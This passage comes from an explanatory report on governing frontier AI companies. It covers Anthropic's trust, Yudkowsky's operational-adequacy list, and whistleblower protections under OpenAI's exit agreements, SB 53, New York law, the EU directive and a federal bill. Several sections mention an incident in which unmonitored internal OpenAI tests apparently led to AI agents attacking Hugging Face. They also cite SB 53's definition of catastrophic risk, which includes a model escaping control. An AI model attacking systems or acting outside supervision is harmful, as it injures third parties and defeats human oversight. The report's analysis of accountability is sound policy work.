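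Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but shareholders might also use it against trustees who were doing their job. The trust also offers no obvious protection against the kind of staff threat that defeated OpenAI's board. If most of Anthropic's staff threatened to follow a dismissed chief executive to a rival, directors chosen by the trustees would face the same choice as Toner and her colleagues. There is no public case of the trust changing a decision that Anthropic's leaders wanted to make, and Amodei himself announced the delay of November 2026.

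### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Each of these devices can fail because of weaknesses elsewhere in the organisation. Yudkowsky tried to list everything a project would need in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (November 2017), after an AI researcher asked him what a good project would look like. He describes several levels of performance on each dimension, from "token" upwards. The table gives his "adequate" level, with an assessment of what outsiders could verify.

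| Dimension | What is adequate | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | Who the directors are and what powers they have, but not what they understand |
| Closure | Everyone agrees to keep dangerous research secret, and shares it inside the project only with those who need it | What the company publishes, but little about how it shares research internally |
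| Operational security | Even a major government could not easily steal the work unnoticed | A good deal if the company admits auditors, otherwise mostly its failures |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of their own good ideas, and are committed to preserving people's values and rights | Public promises, and whether the company keeps them |
| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited influence | Who leads the work and what they publish, but only experts can judge its quality |
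| Resources | The project is about two years ahead of everyone else | A rough estimate, from test results and spending |

Outsiders can already see that the leading companies fall short on one dimension. Yudkowsky wanted a project to have a two-year lead so that it could slow down for safety, but Amodei says that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can also see that OpenAI dropped its promise to step aside for a safer rival, which bears on its commitment to the common good. A project that achieved closure by keeping its research secret would make the other five dimensions harder for outsiders to check.

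Yudkowsky considered alignment mindset the hardest to achieve, because people who lack it can't recognise it in others and tend not to realise what they are missing. He wrote that a new project would in practice have to trust either him or Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, though he did not entirely rule out one with Christiano in technical command. The most important item on the list therefore depends on the judgement of the person who wrote it, so an executive and a dissenting scientist could not settle an argument by consulting the list. Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board, where he has a vote but not technical command.

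The list also assumes that one project will have to keep a dangerous system under control for at least a year, while a leak could destroy the world. If AI develops gradually at several companies, secrecy is less valuable and outside review is more valuable. MIRI stated in 2017 that no existing project met all the conditions on the list. According to comments on *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), MIRI had tried several times to revise the document, was never happy with the result, and finally published it almost unchanged because it wanted franker public discussion.

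*Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* later cited the list in arguing that AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for the rigorous engineering that AGI would require. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* also uses the idea, arguing that a company must make organisational adequacy one of its top three priorities, because it will not achieve it if it is only in the top seven.

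No company is known to have changed a decision because of Yudkowsky's list. The most useful requirement on it is that the person responsible for alignment should have enough influence to do the job. Outsiders can sometimes check this by looking at who wins an argument over resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost such an argument even though a co-founder was one of its leaders.

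## Laws, outside investigators and public dissent

An employee whose leaders have refused to act can still take a warning to a regulator, a legislator or the public. Until 2024, former OpenAI employees risked losing a great deal of money if they did so.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company. Even admitting the agreement existed would break it, according to her report (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left his job as an OpenAI researcher, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch,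 2026).

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called the clause a mistake and said he had not known about it. Days later, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Vox obtained company documents that contained the equity terms and that Altman and other executives had signed. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause. The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Someone who had $2 million at stake and saw a one in ten chance of losing it by speaking would face an expected loss of $200,000.

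OpenAI backed down within days. In a memo seen by CNBC and quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, it told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or hold them to the ban on criticism. Outside pressure clearly changed the company's policy, but this depended on a leak and on the company's embarrassment. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the promise did not change the law, so another AI company could still offer its staff similar terms.

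### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no withholding of vested equity as punishment for it.
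2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public if they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, although the company had apologised weeks before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign openly.

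The signers also explained that existing law did not help them, because most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared involved no illegal act. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose tests show that users could trick its new model into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and misdescribes the results in public. It is unclear whether this would be illegal, so an employee who quietly told a government agency might have no remedy if the company fired them.

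Federal law may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, this could cover an employee who reports that the company misled investors about a danger. It would not cover one who reports a danger that the company had honestly disclosed.

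### California's SB 53

California was the first state to write whistleblower rules for these companies. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, including of SB 53 itself. Only a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, is also protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

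That danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't need proof, and can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate.

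LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the California law. A model that threatened 49 lives would fall below the law's threshold, and one that threatened hundreds in separate incidents might too. A court might decide that the law covers every security engineer, or only a small team that handles catastrophic risks. The law leaves out contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models, and it does not explicitly protect anyone who goes public. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group the law protects.

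The largest developers must also run an anonymous channel for covered employees. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. LawAI warns that if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, the company could guess who wrote a report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it from trying to identify them.

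In a lawsuit, an employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This burden of proof could matter a great deal, because outsiders usually can't tell why somebody lost a job. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said that her objections had nothing to do with it. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI fired three more employees in October, one of whom believed the reason was "prioritizing safety". SB 53 would probably not have helped the executive, because her reported objections did not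 concern a catastrophe as the law defines it.

The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, SB 53's threshold for a large company, takes in $10,000 in under 11 minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is therefore a more serious deterrent.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The act has no whistleblower section of its own, but Section 740 of the state's labour law already protects people in any industry who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Section 740 covers many contractors, and LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can count as such a danger.

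The RAISE Act gives these people more to report. A large developer must tell the state about a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 normally allows 15 days. An employee who knows that the company has not disclosed an incident will therefore be able to report a violation after three days.

The European Union made more AI dangers illegal instead of widening what employees may report, as California did. Article 87 of its AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, and the protection took effect in August 2026. People can also report anonymously to the EU's AI Office through an online tool that opened in November 2025. The directive protects only reports of breaches, but the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that neglects a serious danger may be breaking the law.

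The directive also comes closest to meeting the fourth request of the 2024 letter. It protects people who go public if the authorities do not act in time, or who have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. It covers contractors, job applicants, former staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. However, member states apply it through their own laws, which might not protect an engineer dismissed in San Francisco.

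### The federal bill and the fear of leaks

Three senators from each party introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger". They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a superior. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Someone who won a case would get their job back, compensation and double their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, backs the bill but would like it to cover more kinds of people.

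As far as public reports show, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had not become law by early December 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups had urged the committee handling the bill to back it. The bill was still in that committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Its best chance was an amendment that Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed in June to add nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill. If Congress passes neither version before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

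Companies have a legitimate reason to worry about such laws. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees give valuable secrets to competitors. With AI, a leak could also endanger the public, because people who obtained a stolen model might remove its safeguards. The federal bill limits this risk by protecting reports made inside the company or to government, but not reports to newspapers or campaign groups. Any of the 535 members of Congress could still leak a secret, but a company would find it hard to argue that nobody in government should hear about a serious danger.

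Because of this limit, the bill would not have protected the kind of public warning that Kokotajlo wanted to be free to give. The word "specific" excludes other warnings too, and Bullock and Arnold expect that reports of "highly speculative future harms" will probably have no protection. Many of the problems on Wei Dai's list could fall into that category, because few officials would recognise them as dangers. Plover's scientist might also go unprotected, since she could show that a test score was misleading but not who would get hurt. These laws are most useful to people whose warnings are already easy to understand.

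### Would the rules have covered the two OpenAI employees?

The two employees' warning to OpenAI's executives about unmonitored tests was also easy to understand. Nobody has published their job titles or the full emails, so the answers below are provisional.

| Rule | Would the employees qualify? | Would the warning qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes for a breach of law; for other dangers, only if managing such risks was part of their jobs | If they reasonably feared a catastrophe, or OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework |
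| New York labour law | If they worked in New York | Probably, if they described a specific danger to the public |
| EU directive | Doubtful for staff in the United States | If it revealed a breach of the AI Act |
| Federal bill, if passed | Yes | Probably, on the same condition as in New York |

SB 53 counts emails to top executives as reports to a superior, and the dangers it lists include an attack by unsupervised AI agents. But for the law to cover their emails, the employees would have needed reason to fear an attack that killed dozens of people or did $1 billion of damage. The reported harm from the Hugging Face break-in was far smaller.

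They might have done better to report a broken promise. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the framework must describe how the company handles risks from models it uses internally. If OpenAI promised in its framework to monitor such tests, any employee could have reported the lack of monitoring as a breach. Without a definite promise there was no breach to report, so a company that makes vaguer promises gives its staff less to report.

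Protection from retaliation would probably not have changed the executives' reply. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished either employee, and none of these laws requires an executive to fix the problem. The anonymous channel might have helped more, because the directors would eventually have heard about the complaint. But if they received such reports every three months, a complaint filed just after a mid-April meeting would have reached them in mid-July, after the break-in.

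The employees could also have gone to the attorney general, but only if they thought it was safe. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would protect an employee in a similar case, who foresaw the breach and told a government body. Employees may well decide to say nothing if they have to hire a lawyer to find out whether they are protected.

### What more than a million reports show

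Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who study accounting, found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) that a growing number of employee complaints is not the sign of trouble executives may take it for. They obtained more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through systems run by NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines and the software behind them. They then compared how much each company's staff used the system with the lawsuits and fines the company later faced.

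Companies with more reports tended to have fewer legal problems. Stubben and Welch wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that a one standard deviation increase in the use of reporting systems, meaning a typical difference between companies, was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less in settlements over three years. This suggests that more reports did not simply mean more wrongdoing, since companies with more wrongdoing would be expected to face more lawsuits.

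The result does not prove that the reports prevented anything, because nobody assigned companies at random to receive more of them. Suppose half of all companies have managers who listen. Their staff file 30 reports a year per 1,000 employees, and 20 per cent of these companies face a lawsuit. In the other half, staff file ten reports a year per 1,000 employees, and 30 per cent of the companies face a lawsuit. The hotline may have done nothing to cause this difference, since managers who listen may also treat people better and fix faults that nobody reported. If so, a company with bad managers would gain little by installing a hotline.

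The study is also weak evidence about AI projects, because most reports to corporate hotlines concern personnel matters, such as a supervisor's behaviour, and lawsuits are a poor measure of whether a company avoided a catastrophe. It does give directors a reason to be suspicious of a channel that nobody uses. Outsiders may soon learn a little about how much staff use the new AI rules. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees, though this will not include reports that stay inside a company.

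### Employees appeal to the government

The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had over 1,200 signatures when Nolan (2026) covered it in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, and eventually more than 1,300. The signers wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked for US support for an international effort to build the tools needed for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

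Most of the 2024 signers had left their companies, and they wanted their former employers to stop silencing people. The 2026 letter was much safer to sign because its request would also bind rivals and leaders had signed it too. An employee takes little risk by publicly agreeing with the chief scientist, so the 2026 letter is weaker evidence that staff can dissent freely. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went a little further in his comment and wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

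The US government's first response was mostly voluntary. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. By December, a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act came closer to what the employees wanted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let a federal agency limit how fast the capabilities of developers' models grow. The letter may have helped put the idea on the agenda, as may the summer's break-ins. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

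### Investigators who can demand records

A letter leaves executives free to decide what to disclose. METR could examine the Hugging Face breach only on OpenAI's terms. Government investigators can insist on more information than a company offers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

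If the FTC obtains internal warnings, it can compare them with what the companies told the public. A company might have deceived its customers, for example, if it called its tests well monitored when its own staff had said otherwise. The FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive business practices fit openly admitted dangers less well, because a company that says its technology could kill everyone has not deceived its customers about that risk.

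California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The two employees' emails could be important evidence, since it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable after staff have described it in writing. OpenAI can respond that the employees complained about monitoring and did not predict an attack on another company. California can also ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over relevant records, which might include the exchange with the executives and the approval to restart the tests. Florida has gone further and asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. Neither state has won its case, so it is too early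 to say whether the courts will make any leader change course.

Congress is also likely to investigate AI companies. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) tracks incoming committee chairs' promises to do so. Committees can subpoena emails and question executives under oath, though they often do so long after the decision they are investigating.

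Outside safety auditors could arrive earlier because, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has told the leading developers to hire them by December 31. Their usefulness will depend largely on what they are allowed to see and whether a company can replace an auditor it finds inconvenient. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use. That would suit a case like the July breach, because a regulator that examined only finished products would never have seen the prototype behind most of the breach.

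### The incentive to write less down

Lawsuits and subpoenas can make leaders take a written warning seriously, but they can also make leaders wish nobody had written it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident for which a court would award $1 billion, or $3 billion if emails showed that executives knew of the danger. With the emails, the company's expected bill is $30 million, so it should be willing to spend $20 million to prevent the accident. If staff had raised the danger only by phone, the expected bill would be $10 million, and the $20 million would not seem worth spending. The company can therefore lower its expected bill for free by telling staff to phone instead of writing.

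Large technology companies have responded to legal risk by avoiding written records. When the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, he criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. At an AI company, that habit would hide evidence from courts and also from engineers, who need to be able to read what other teams wrote months earlier about a strange result.

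Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by making a missing record worse for a company than an embarrassing one, or by reducing the risk to people who write honest records. American aviation takes the second approach by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. SB 53 is closer to the first, because a company that receives a report through the anonymous channel must send monthly updates and inform its directors, even if its lawyers would prefer to have no record. However, the two OpenAI employees reportedly wrote ordinary emails, for which the law doesn't require monthly updates.
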